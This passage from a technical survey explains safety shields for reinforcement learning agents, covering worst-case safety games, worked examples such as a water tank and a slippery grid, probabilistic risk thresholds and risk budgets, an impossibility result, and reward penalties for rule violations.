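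where νX stands for the largest set X that equals the set on the right. Wonham and Ramadge describe their largest controllable set as a largest fixed point in the same sense.

Könighofer and colleagues run the computation in the opposite direction, starting with the unsafe states and adding dangerous ones. In their example, a drone crosses a grid of cells in wind that can blow it off course. From a cell beside a building, the drone can go north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way, so the cell is dangerous even though the drone hasn't crashed. The next round adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into a dangerous cell. In this version the agent moves before the environment, but the moves alternate in the same way and only the starting point of a round differs.

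The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph, so the difficulty is the graph's size. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but they expect some real applications to need many more.

Once the program has found W, the shield is easy to read off. In game state g, after label ℓ, the allowed actions are

allowed(g, ℓ) = {a : δ(g, ℓ, a) in W}.

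The same definition works for some rules beyond safety. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a class of specifications that can include liveness requirements, and its shield allows exactly the transitions that stay in the winning region.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the whole construction on the hot-water tank, which holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, depending on how much hot water people use. The designers do not know how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn which levels use little energy, but the shield does not need to take energy into account.

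The rule has four parts:

- G(level > 0): the tank never runs dry.
- G(level < 100): the tank never overflows.
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)): a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps.
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)): a valve that has just opened stays open for two more steps.

Each step lasts one second, so each new valve setting lasts at least three seconds. While the valve is open, at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 litre flows out per step, so the level never falls, and it rises by at most 2 litres per step. While the valve is closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre per step and never rises.

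When the agent opens the valve, it must keep it open for three seconds, so up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres can flow in if nobody uses any water. The level has to stay below 100 litres, so, measured in whole litres, it must be 93 or less when the agent opens the valve. When the agent closes the valve, up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres can flow out before the agent may reopen it. At least 1 litre has to remain, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more.

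The removal procedure finds the same limits without using the three-second sums. Suppose the level is always a whole number from 1 to 99 and the agent moves first in each round, as in the version by Könighofer and colleagues. The valve rule's monitor has six live states, which record the valve's setting and how many more steps it is locked (0, 1 or 2). Pairing each of these with each level gives 6 × 99 = 594 safe states.

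1. In the first round, the program removes the states in which the valve is locked open and the level is 98 or 99, because the next step could bring it to 100 or above. It also removes those in which the valve is locked shut at level 1. That makes six states.
2. In the second round, it removes the states in which the valve is locked open for two more steps at 96 or 97, because the level could rise to 98 or 99 with one locked step left. For the same reason, it removes the state in which the valve is locked shut for two more steps at level 2. That makes three more.
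3. In the third round, it finds nothing to remove.

The remaining 585 states are the winning region:

| Valve | Further steps locked | Winning levels |
|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 1–99 |
| open | 1 | 1–97 |
| open | 2 | 1–95 |
| closed | 0 | 1–99 |
| closed | 1 | 2–99 |
| closed | 2 | 3–99 |

Opening the valve leads to the third row, with up to 2 litres more in the tank. The new level must be at most 95, so the old one must be at most 93. Closing the valve leads to the last row, with up to 1 litre less in the tank, which gives the lower limit of 4. A shield that checked only the next step would allow the valve to open at 97, because the level could not exceed 99 one second later. The tank might then overflow while the valve was locked open.

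The table also determines what the agent may do with an unlocked valve. An open valve may stay open up to level 97 and must close at 98 or 99. A closed valve may stay closed down to level 2 and must open at 1. Between these extremes, the agent is mostly free to choose and can use this freedom to save energy.

Alshiekh and colleagues' game has 602 states, including an error state and a paradise state. The other 600 match six valve situations combined with 100 water levels, one level more than in the calculation above. Most of the states are winning. In one state they discuss, closing the valve might do no harm, because the water level could stay the same for a second. The shield still blocks that action, because it must allow for every flow consistent with the abstraction. Their program computed the tank's shield in less than a second.

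### Before or after the agent

A shield can act at two points in the loop between agent and environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first arrangement preemptive shielding, and later authors call it a pre-shield. At each step, the shield reads the current label and gives the agent a list of allowed actions. The agent picks one, the environment carries it out, and the shield updates its state from the label and the chosen action. In the water tank at level 95, with the valve closed and unlocked, the list contains only "stay closed".

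With a pre-shield, the agent always makes the final decision, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. Könighofer and colleagues note that versions of several common algorithms can do this, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. Adding a pre-shield to other algorithms can be difficult.

In the second arrangement, called post-posed shielding or a post-shield, the agent chooses an action and the shield then checks it. The shield passes on safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with allowed ones. The agent needs no information about the shield, so engineers can add one to a policy that has finished learning.

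The shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. The basic construction uses an arbitrary but fixed allowed action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists alternatives, such as a standard response like braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest expected return by the agent's own estimate.

The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the first safe one. Suppose the robot has been on a bomb for two steps and ranks Stay first, then left, then up. If the cell on the left is clear and the robot does not slip, the shield rejects Stay and moves it left. The shield picks an action outside the ranking only when every ranked action is unsafe. The designer also has to decide whether a rejected action receives a penalty or the reward of its replacement, which affects what the agent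 learns.

Both arrangements enforce the same winning region, so they are equally safe. In practice, the choice between them has often depended on the available software. Pranger and Könighofer observe that the theory of shielding is well studied but that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom applied it, partly because they had to connect the shield to their programs by hand. Their Python library provides both arrangements as ready-made wrappers around an environment. Users must supply the model, and they can compute worst-case shields by replacing its probabilities with an adversary's choices.

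### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield never runs out of actions, that it enforces the rule, and that it blocks no more than it has to. All three proofs assume the game begins in the winning region. Otherwise, no shield can guarantee the rule under the given abstraction, and Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to lower the safety requirements if they can.

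The first result follows from how the program computes W. When the removal stops, every remaining state has, for each possible label, an action that leads to a remaining state. An agent that starts in W and takes only allowed actions therefore stays in W and always has an allowed action.

The proof of correctness is almost as short. The first component of the game state is the monitor, which reads the same labels and actions that the agent produces. A play that stays in W cannot reach the error state, so the monitor can enter a violation state only if the abstraction has already reached its mismatch state, meaning the environment has behaved in a way the designers ruled out.

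Minimal interference is harder to prove. Suppose the shield blocks an action a after some history. By construction, the environment player then has a strategy that forces a violation after a, using only labels that the abstraction allows. Because the rule is a safety property, this violation would happen after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the abstraction and everything the agent has observed so far, and in which every continuation the abstraction allows has a positive probability. Taking a in this environment would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed a would therefore fail in at least one environment it is supposed to cover.

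The result compares the shield only with others that must work in every environment consistent with the same abstraction, so a minimal shield can still block actions that are harmless in the real environment. Suppose the pipe to the water tank never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then raise the level to at most 99.5 litres, but a shield based on the limit of 2 litres per second blocks it. The same construction would allow the valve to open if the abstraction were more accurate. A shield's permissiveness, or how much of the agent's own choice it leaves untouched, therefore depends largely on the quality of the abstraction.

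For a post-shield, the result covers only the timing of the shield's interventions. It does not guarantee that the replacement action is close to the one the agent chose, which is one reason to use rankings.

### When any risk counts as certain

The most obvious objection is that this kind of shield ignores how likely a violation is. It blocks any action that would let the environment force one, whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion.

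The slippery bomb grid, where one action in ten goes wrong, is an extreme case. The safety game counts every possible outcome, however unlikely, so the environment player can make the robot take any of its five actions at every step. It can then steer the robot from any connected cell to a bomb and hold it there for three steps, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists.

The actual risk can be tiny. If the robot is ten cells away from the nearest bomb and never tries to approach it, the quickest violation takes ten slips towards the bomb and two failed attempts to leave it. Each of these twelve events has probability 0.025, so the whole sequence has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. But if the robot runs for ever, some such sequence will eventually occur with probability 1, so the game correctly implies that no policy can guarantee that the robot never breaks the rule.

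Könighofer and colleagues argue that the worst-case view offers absolute guarantees, which can be essential in certain safety-critical applications, though they concede that it may be too conservative. It also requires no probabilities, which designers may not have enough data to estimate. In one of their simulations, a delivery drone shares the air with a second drone, and the shield assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so nobody has to predict its behavior. The shielded drone never violated the safety rule, even during training.

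Designers can also limit how pessimistic the game is by choosing which environment moves the abstraction includes. The tank's abstraction allows the outflow to vary between 0 and 1 litre per second but does not include a burst pipe. This keeps the winning region large, with only nine of the 594 states lost in the whole-litre version. But the guarantee then does not cover a burst pipe, and a designer who leaves out every unlikely event to get a usable shield has made an unstated judgement about probability.

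The approach works best where disturbances have firm limits, as the flows in the tank do, and poorly where a rare failure is possible at every step. Könighofer and colleagues make this point about sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. They argue that a model without failures would be too optimistic, while one in which the sensors always fail would be too pessimistic to produce a useful shield.

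## The case for allowing a small, bounded risk of violation

On the slippery bomb grid, no shield can rule out every violation. In other environments such a shield exists but allows the agent almost no choice of action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues) simulated a 15-cell corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A shield that blocked all avoidable risk accepted just 2.0% of the choices made by an agent trained only for reward.

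The alternative is to accept violations with a probability of up to epsilon, the safety threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that cannot rule out colliding with other aircraft that behave very irregularly. They argue that a low risk of collision may be acceptable in such cases.

The threshold usually needs a time limit, because even a tiny risk at every step makes a violation certain in a task that never ends. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often count only violations within the next h steps, where h might be the length of a mission or the expected battery life. The threshold also applies to each run separately, so an epsilon of 0.01 allows an average of ten violations in a thousand training episodes. That is too many if a single violation would be a disaster.

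### The least achievable risk

The calculation uses the product of the environment and the monitor. For a product state x, the least violation probability, least(x), is the probability of breaking the rule from x if the agent does everything it can to avoid that. It is 1 if the monitor is already in a violation state. For any other x,

least(x) = the minimum of least(x, a) over all actions a, where

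least(x, a) = Σ P⊗(x, a, x′) · least(x′).

The sum runs over all next product states x′, and the correct solution is again the smallest non-negative one. An agent that always picks a minimising action follows a backup policy, which ignores reward and achieves the least risk from every state.

Linear programming can solve the equations exactly, but it is slow in practice. Most programs use value iteration, which starts with the value 1 for violation states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. After h rounds, each state's value is the minimum probability of a violation within h steps.

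For the robot on bomb b, the pair (b, 2) has the value 0.025 after one round, as before, but (b, 1) is still 0 because the robot cannot break the rule within one step. After two rounds, (b, 1) reaches about 0.0006, the risk of breaking the rule if the robot tries to leave at once. Further rounds add the small risk that it slips back onto a bomb later.

The values approach the true ones from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield with a guarantee needs upper bounds. They use interval iteration, which also computes values that approach the true ones from above. One of their test environments, a version of Pacman, has more than 100,000 states even after they leave the coins out of the safety model.

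### Testing one action at a time

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield for decisions under uncertainty and tried it on Pac-Man and on service robots. The version they published in 2020 allows action a in state x if

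c · least(x, a) ≤ least(x),

where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the shield allows only the least risky actions. With c = 0.5, it allows any action that at most doubles the least violation probability. The test is cheap because it needs only the current product state.

A three-state example from Heck and colleagues shows why this test does not limit the total risk. In states s₀ and s₁, the agent can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut breaks the rule with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state, while the detour always leads there safely. In s₂, the only action breaks the rule with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run. Suppose epsilon is 0.2.

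| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 0.1 |
| shortcut | detour | 0.19 |
| detour | shortcut | 0.19 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 0.271 |

The agent may take either shortcut but not both. (The paper's introduction sets the threshold for this example at 0.1, but at that threshold even one shortcut would be too risky.) The local test cannot enforce this one-shortcut limit because it gives the same result in s₀ and s₁. In both states, the least violation probability is 0.1 and a shortcut raises it to 0.19. If c is below about 0.53, the test allows both shortcuts and the total risk can reach 0.271. If c is higher, it blocks both, although either one alone would be acceptable.

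The test that Könighofer and colleagues favour has the same weakness. They allow an action if least(x, a) is at most epsilon, and 0.19 is below 0.2 in both states. They discuss a similar example, in which the agent meets the threshold if it takes a risky action at most once. The shield could allow the action whenever safe behaviour afterwards would keep the remaining risk low enough, allow it only if the agent has not taken it before, or never allow it. They choose the first option, and concede that an agent could then take the risk at every step and exceed the threshold. They object to keeping count because it restricts the agent for risks it has already survived, and add that methods that keep count tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

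The disagreement is about whether epsilon should limit the risk that still lies ahead or the share of runs that end in a violation. Dangers that the agent has already escaped count only in the second case, because the same choice led to violations in other runs. The difference can be large. With ten states in a row instead of three, an agent that took every shortcut would break the rule with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, even though each shortcut would pass both tests. One remedy, which Goodall and Belardinelli use, is to give each step its own smaller threshold so that the thresholds add up to at most epsilon.

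### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Remembering past risks would solve the three-state example, but Heck and colleagues prove that even perfect memory is not enough in general. They consider two properties that the worst-case shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has when epsilon is 0:

- Safety: whatever the agent's policy, the shielded agent breaks the rule with probability at most epsilon.
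- Full permissiveness: if the agent's own policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Their theorem states that for every epsilon strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both properties.

For epsilon = 0.5, the environment has five states. The agent moves from the starting state to a left or right state, each with probability 0.5. In either one, it can choose a harmless action, which ends the run in the safe state, or a harmful action, which always breaks the rule and leads to the violation state.

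| Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 |
| harmful | harmless | 0.5 |
| harmless | harmful | 0.5 |
| harmful | harmful | 1 |

Suppose a shield had both properties.

1. The agent reaches the left state and proposes the harmful action. Its policy may be the one in the second row, which meets the threshold, so a fully permissive shield must allow the action.
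2. In another run, the agent reaches the right state and proposes the harmful action. Its policy may be the one in the third row, so the shield must allow this action too.
3. An agent that chooses the harmful action in both states therefore never meets any resistance. It breaks the rule with probability 1, so the shield is not safe.

The proof covers other thresholds by letting some runs end before they reach the left or right state. For epsilon = 0.1, the first move leads to the left state, the right state or an immediate violation with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise to the safe ending. One harmful choice then brings the total risk to exactly 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

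The theorem applies even to a shield with an exact model of the environment and a complete record of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. The shield lacks only the agent's plan for the state that this run did not reach. That plan matters because the threshold, epsilon, applies to all runs together. When epsilon is 0, the shield does not need the plan, because a harmful action is forbidden whatever the agent would have done elsewhere.

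### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield that cannot observe the agent's plan has to make an assumption about it. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the least risky actions in every part of the environment that the current run did not enter. It adds up the incurred risk, which is the amount by which the agent's choices so far have raised the probability of a violation above the least achievable one:

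incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(the run up to step k) · (least(xₖ, dₖ) − least(xₖ)).

Here xₖ is the state at step k and dₖ is the agent's choice, which can assign a probability to each action. In that case, least(xₖ, dₖ) is the average of the actions' risks, weighted by these probabilities. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most epsilon minus the least violation probability at the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the least risky actions.

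In the three-state example with epsilon = 0.2, the agent can incur at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of additional risk. Suppose it tosses a fair coin in s₀ to choose between the shortcut and the detour. Its average risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045 and the shield allows the choice. An agent that always took both shortcuts would incur 0.09 in s₀ and another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 in s₁. The total of 0.171 exceeds 0.1, so the optimistic shield would block the second shortcut, which the local tests fail to block.

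But it can let through a policy that exceeds the threshold. Suppose the agent tosses the coin in s₀ and then always takes the shortcut in s₁. If the coin led to the shortcut, the probability of this path to s₁ is 0.45, so the second shortcut adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 and the total is 0.0855. If the coin led to the detour, the second shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and the total is 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the shortcut either way. The policy's actual excess includes both branches and is 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305, so its violation probability is 0.2305.

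The pessimistic shield instead assumes the riskiest possible behaviour in the rest of the environment. In s₀ the greatest violation probability is 0.271, and the agent must reduce this by at least 0.071 before the shield allows any avoidable risk. After the coin toss, the greatest violation probability is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, a reduction of only 0.0405. The shield therefore blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the detour. After the detour it is 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the agent may take the shortcut in s₁.

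The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the threshold, but it guarantees only that the choices in the current run could belong to such a policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may block a choice whenever the agent's behaviour so far could belong to an unsafe policy. In the left and right states, it allows only the harmless actions.

Between these extremes are saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. In the same environment, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only in the left state, and another allows it only in the right state. More generally, for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the harmful action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of these shields is more permissive than another in both states, so the designer has to choose how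 much risk to allow in each.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They use a log of the agent's behaviour to get close to one. The offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the least risky actions. For each logged choice in turn, a program computes the highest violation probability that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice only if this probability is at most epsilon. If the log contains the harmful action on the left before the one on the right, the program adds the left one, at a worst-case risk of 0.5, and rejects the right one. A useless risk early in the log can therefore exclude a useful one later.

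The online version needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. Whether a run passed through the left state or the right one, the program would approve the harmful action in that state. Each approval would look acceptable by itself, but the agent would break the rule in every run.

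### What the shields did in simulation

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated tasks: the corridor, drone delivery on a smaller and a larger grid, and a power-management task in which the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each task had a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. The researchers tested each agent at three thresholds, for 36 combinations in total. For each combination, they determined the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed in the first 50 steps. They built each offline shield from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

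In all four tasks, some policy can avoid violations entirely. The test by Jansen and colleagues then offers no advantage, because the least violation probability at the start is 0 and no action with a positive risk can pass. Heck and colleagues therefore also tried an additive version, which allows an action if it raises the least risk by no more than a fixed amount. The table shows some results for the greedy agent. In the last two columns, the violation probability comes first and the share of allowed choices second.

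| Task | Epsilon | Violation probability without a shield | Classical shield: choices allowed | Additive local test | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% |
| corridor | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% |
| power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.050; 84.8% |
| drone, smaller grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.200; 65.6% |
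| drone, larger grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% |

The classical shield allows only the least risky actions, so its violation probability was 0 throughout. The two shields differed most in the corridor at epsilon = 0.2, where the offline shield allowed 96.8% of choices and the classical shield allowed 2.0%. However, the greedy agent met this threshold without a shield, and a fully permissive shield would have allowed every choice. The result at epsilon = 0.1 is more informative because the unshielded agent exceeded that threshold. The offline shield reduced the risk to the limit and still allowed ten times as many choices as the classical shield. At epsilon = 0.05, it allowed no more choices than the classical shield.

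With the additive local test, the violation probability exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In power management, the greedy agent acted almost exactly as it would have without a shield, with a violation probability of 0.479 at all three thresholds, the lowest of which was 0.01. With the random agent on the larger drone grid, the violation probability was 0.101 at a threshold of 0.05. On the same grid, with the greedy agent and epsilon = 0.2, the test happened to stay within the limit and allowed more than the offline shield. Because the test doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold, a designer who relies on it has to check each combination of agent and task.

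In practice, the optimistic shield was no better than the additive test, and the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical one. Remembering the history often made a shield more permissive. With the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid at epsilon = 0.2, the offline shield allowed 65.6% of the choices with memory and 23.9% without it. In power management, however, the version without memory was slightly more permissive.

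The new shields need more computing power than the classical shield. With the greedy agent at epsilon = 0.2, the classical shield processed between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second on a single processor core, the offline shield between 1,600 and 2,300, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The classical shield used at most about 11 megabytes of additional memory, while the online shield used up to 432. For most tasks, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps. These computing requirements are moderate, but the models are small, and both the construction and the guarantee depend on the designer knowing every transition probability.

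### Letting the agent divide its risk budget

The shields so far have to guess what the agent would do in other runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove the need to guess by making the agent commit itself in advance. Their method, ProbShield, adds a number y to the product state, which is the violation probability that the agent may still use up. At the start, y equals epsilon. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The shield accepts this combination under two conditions:

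1. The average of the assigned budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most y.
2. No state receives a budget below its least violation probability, or below the upper bound that the program has computed for it.

After the environment has moved, the budget assigned to the new state becomes the new y.

These conditions guarantee that the probability of a violation is at most epsilon. A violation state has a least violation probability of 1, so its budget must be 1. Under the first condition, the average budget over all possible runs never exceeds epsilon. Budgets are never negative, and every run that has broken the rule has a budget of 1, so the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed epsilon either. This holds at every step of training, whatever the agent has learned so far.

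In the three-state example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.2. Taking the shortcut in s₀ uses 0.1 for the direct risk of a violation. The remaining 0.1 has to cover s₁, which the agent reaches with probability 0.9, so s₁ can receive at most 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.111. The shortcut in s₁ requires 0.19, so the agent cannot take it with probability 1. If the agent takes the detour in s₀ instead, it can keep the full 0.2 and take the shortcut later. The monitor can therefore store a single number, the remaining budget, instead of a record of past risks. Because this number can take any value between 0 and 1, the monitor no longer has a finite number of states.

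The agent can also choose its actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average over those actions. When the threshold epsilon is 0, the method is almost the same as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues. For larger thresholds, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield has as high a return as the best policy that meets the threshold, provided the least violation probabilities are exact. If the program has only upper bounds on these probabilities, the return approaches this optimum as the bounds improve, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below epsilon.

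A risk budget makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn how to distribute it as well as how to act. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues expect that this may slow learning. In their simulations, with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Their method also requires knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) replaces these with a learned estimate of the risk, but its guarantee then depends on that estimate's accuracy, and its theoretical results concentrate on deterministic environments.

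### How a shield can be both sound and optimal

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published a month after Heck and colleagues' paper, extends ProbShield to environments whose transition probabilities are known only within ranges. It presents its shield as sound and optimal, meaning that the shield admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones, which Heck and colleagues appear to have proved impossible.

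The two papers define a shield differently. In Heck and colleagues' definition, a shield receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice of action, and returns a choice of action. In the robust version, the agent must also supply an auxiliary action, which assigns budgets to the possible next states. In the example with left and right states and epsilon = 0.5, an agent that intends the harmful action only in the left state assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts. An agent that intends the harmful action only in the right state does the reverse. An agent that intends it in both states would have to assign 1 to each, and the shield would refuse at the first step because the average would be 1.

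Requiring agents to declare budgets breaks the first step of the impossibility theorem's proof, which relies on the shield being unable to distinguish the safe policy from the unsafe one in the left state. With declared budgets, the two policies differ before any random transition occurs. The auxiliary actions therefore account for the difference between the results, although this explanation is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

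If the transition probabilities are known exactly, any policy that meets the threshold can pass unchanged. It only has to declare, for each next state, its true probability of breaking the rule from there. These probabilities average out to the policy's current risk, and none can be lower than the least violation probability possible from that state. The formal optimality theorem is weaker. For every safe policy, some policy with valid declarations earns at least as high a return, up to a small tolerance.

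The tolerance depends on how tight the upper bounds are. Suppose they are at most 0.001 too high, the bound for the starting state is 0.05 below epsilon, and the total return always lies between −1 and 1. The best shielded policy then falls short of the best safe policy by at most about 0.04. If the shield uses a simplified model of the environment, the theorem also requires each history in that model to correspond to only one history in the real environment.

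Whether this helps a designer depends on what supplies the declarations. An agent that learns under the shield can learn to make them, though in the experiments for the robust version a heuristic helped to choose them. The threshold holds under any heuristic because the shield checks every declaration, but a poor heuristic can reduce reward. If a fixed rule made all the declarations, the shield would again be an ordinary one and the impossibility theorem would apply. For example, a rule that always gave the left and right states 0.5 each would stop an agent from taking the harmful action with probability 1 on either side, even if its policy met the threshold.

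A trained agent usually proposes actions without risk budgets. Its designers can reconstruct suitable budgets if they can calculate what the policy would do in every state it might reach. If they can only observe its choices as it makes them, they have to use a shield like the one Heck and colleagues construct, which will sometimes block a policy that would have met the threshold.

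## The case for penalising violations instead of blocking them

The shields described so far need a model of the environment, either a worst-case abstraction or a set of transition probabilities. Many designers have neither. They can instead let the agent act freely and penalise it for breaking the rule, so that it learns to avoid violations the same way it learns to collect reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* cites shielding's need for a model as a reason to prefer learning methods of this kind.

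Penalising violations requires only the monitor and a way to read labels while the agent runs. The agent learns in the product of environment and monitor. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used there, and that if an algorithm is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, the guarantee still holds in the product. After training, the policy still takes the monitor's state as an input, but no other program has to check or replace its actions.

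### A price for entering the violation state

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads labels, like a monitor, and also sets the agent's reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot in an office has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one state for when the robot has no coffee and another for when it does. Delivering the coffee ends the episode with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends it with a reward of 0.

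A robot that breaks a decoration loses the chance of a later reward but receives no other punishment. This only weakly deters an agent that has not yet discovered how to earn any reward. In the experiments, the best agents learned optimal policies for four office tasks that all forbade breaking decorations. But the results show reward per step, not how many decorations the agents broke while learning.

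A designer can strengthen the deterrent by subtracting a penalty c from the reward when the monitor enters the violation state. Suppose a risky choice earns g more reward than the safe one before penalties and raises the probability of a violation by p. The risky choice then adds pc to the expected penalty, so it still has the higher expected return whenever g exceeds pc.

For the robot on bomb b, using the permitted second step raises the risk from about 0.0006 to 0.0225, an increase p of about 0.022. Suppose the second step earns an extra reward of 0.5. With a penalty of 10, the expected loss is 0.22, so the agent learns to stay. It leaves at once only if the penalty is above 0.5 / 0.022, or about 23. With a penalty of 100, it would also give up an extra reward of 2, which the designer might have thought worth the risk.

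The designer would have to know both g and p to choose c in advance, and p depends on the environment model that this approach is meant to do without. In practice, designers try several penalties. They also have to adjust the penalty when the rewards change, since doubling every reward doubles the penalty needed. A shield needs no such adjustment because the actions it allows do not depend on the rewards.

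In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran such trials with rules about sequences of actions. One rule forbade "dithering", which means moving left, right, left and right in succession, or the reverse. They applied it to each joint of a simulated running robot and raised the penalty from zero in four steps. The average number of violations per episode fell from 81 to 73, 62, 43 and 17, so even the largest penalty did not eliminate them. Moderate penalties improved the robot's running, raising the average reward from 1,459 to 2,055 and 2,524. The reward then fell to 1,495 and, at the largest penalty, to 639, which is less than half the reward without a penalty.

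They also tested a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row in Atari games. In Breakout, a small penalty reduced violations from 13.6 to 0.45 per 100 steps, with no loss of reward. In Seaquest, the largest penalty they tried reduced them from 9.7 to 2.7. These results are old and used the algorithms of the time, but they show that a fixed penalty can make violations much less frequent. Jerky movements wear out a robot gradually, so having fewer of them is an improvement, and the designer can treat the penalty as a measure of the wear. If a single violation would destroy the robot, a reduction of this size would not be enough.

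### Charging for danger before the violation

A penalty that applies only in the violation state gives the agent little information, because nothing distinguishes a near miss from a safe step. If the designer compensates with a very large penalty, Quint and colleagues warn, the agent may become needlessly cautious early in training and explore too slowly. They therefore add a graded cost, which rises as the monitor gets closer to a violation:

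graded cost = cost(q′) + β · (γ · Φ(q′) − Φ(q)), with Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q) / T₀).

Here q and q′ are the monitor's states before and after the step, β sets the size of the added term, and γ is the discount factor. T(q) is the average number of steps from q to the next violation, which the program estimates from the agent's recent episodes. T₀ is the episode length divided by the permitted number of violations. The danger Φ rises from near 0 when a violation is far off to near 1 when one is imminent.

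Suppose T₀ is 40 steps, and the bomb counter's states 0, 1 and 2 are on average 80, 40 and 10 steps from a violation. Their danger values are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.84. With β and γ both set to 1, the robot loses 0.25 of reward for its first step on a bomb and 0.34 for the second, and gets 0.59 back when it leaves. A visit that keeps the rule therefore doesn't change the total reward, but the robot is penalised for approaching a violation before it breaks the rule. This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which changes when the agent receives its rewards without changing which policies are best.

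The technique can still mislead an agent early in training. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a program that computes such values automatically from a reward machine. In the coffee task, the shaped reward for breaking a decoration is 0.9 if the robot has no coffee and 1.0 if it does. The theory requires every state that ends an episode to have the same potential, so the program cannot assign different potentials to breaking a decoration and delivering the coffee. Delivery earns 2.0 after shaping and remains the best plan, but an agent that has never delivered coffee receives its first large reward for breaking a decoration.

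In Quint and colleagues' navigation tests, their graded cost improved the trade-off between return and cost only when the penalty was small.

### A cost limit with a learned price

The designer can also set a limit on the expected cost and let a program find the penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return J_r(π) while keeping its expected cost J_c(π) within that limit.

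The meaning of the limit depends on how the monitor assigns the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 when the monitor first enters the violation state and 0 at every other step, without discounting. A run that breaks the rule then costs 1 in total and any other run costs 0, so

J_c(π) = 1 · Pr(violation) + 0 · Pr(no violation) = Pr(violation).

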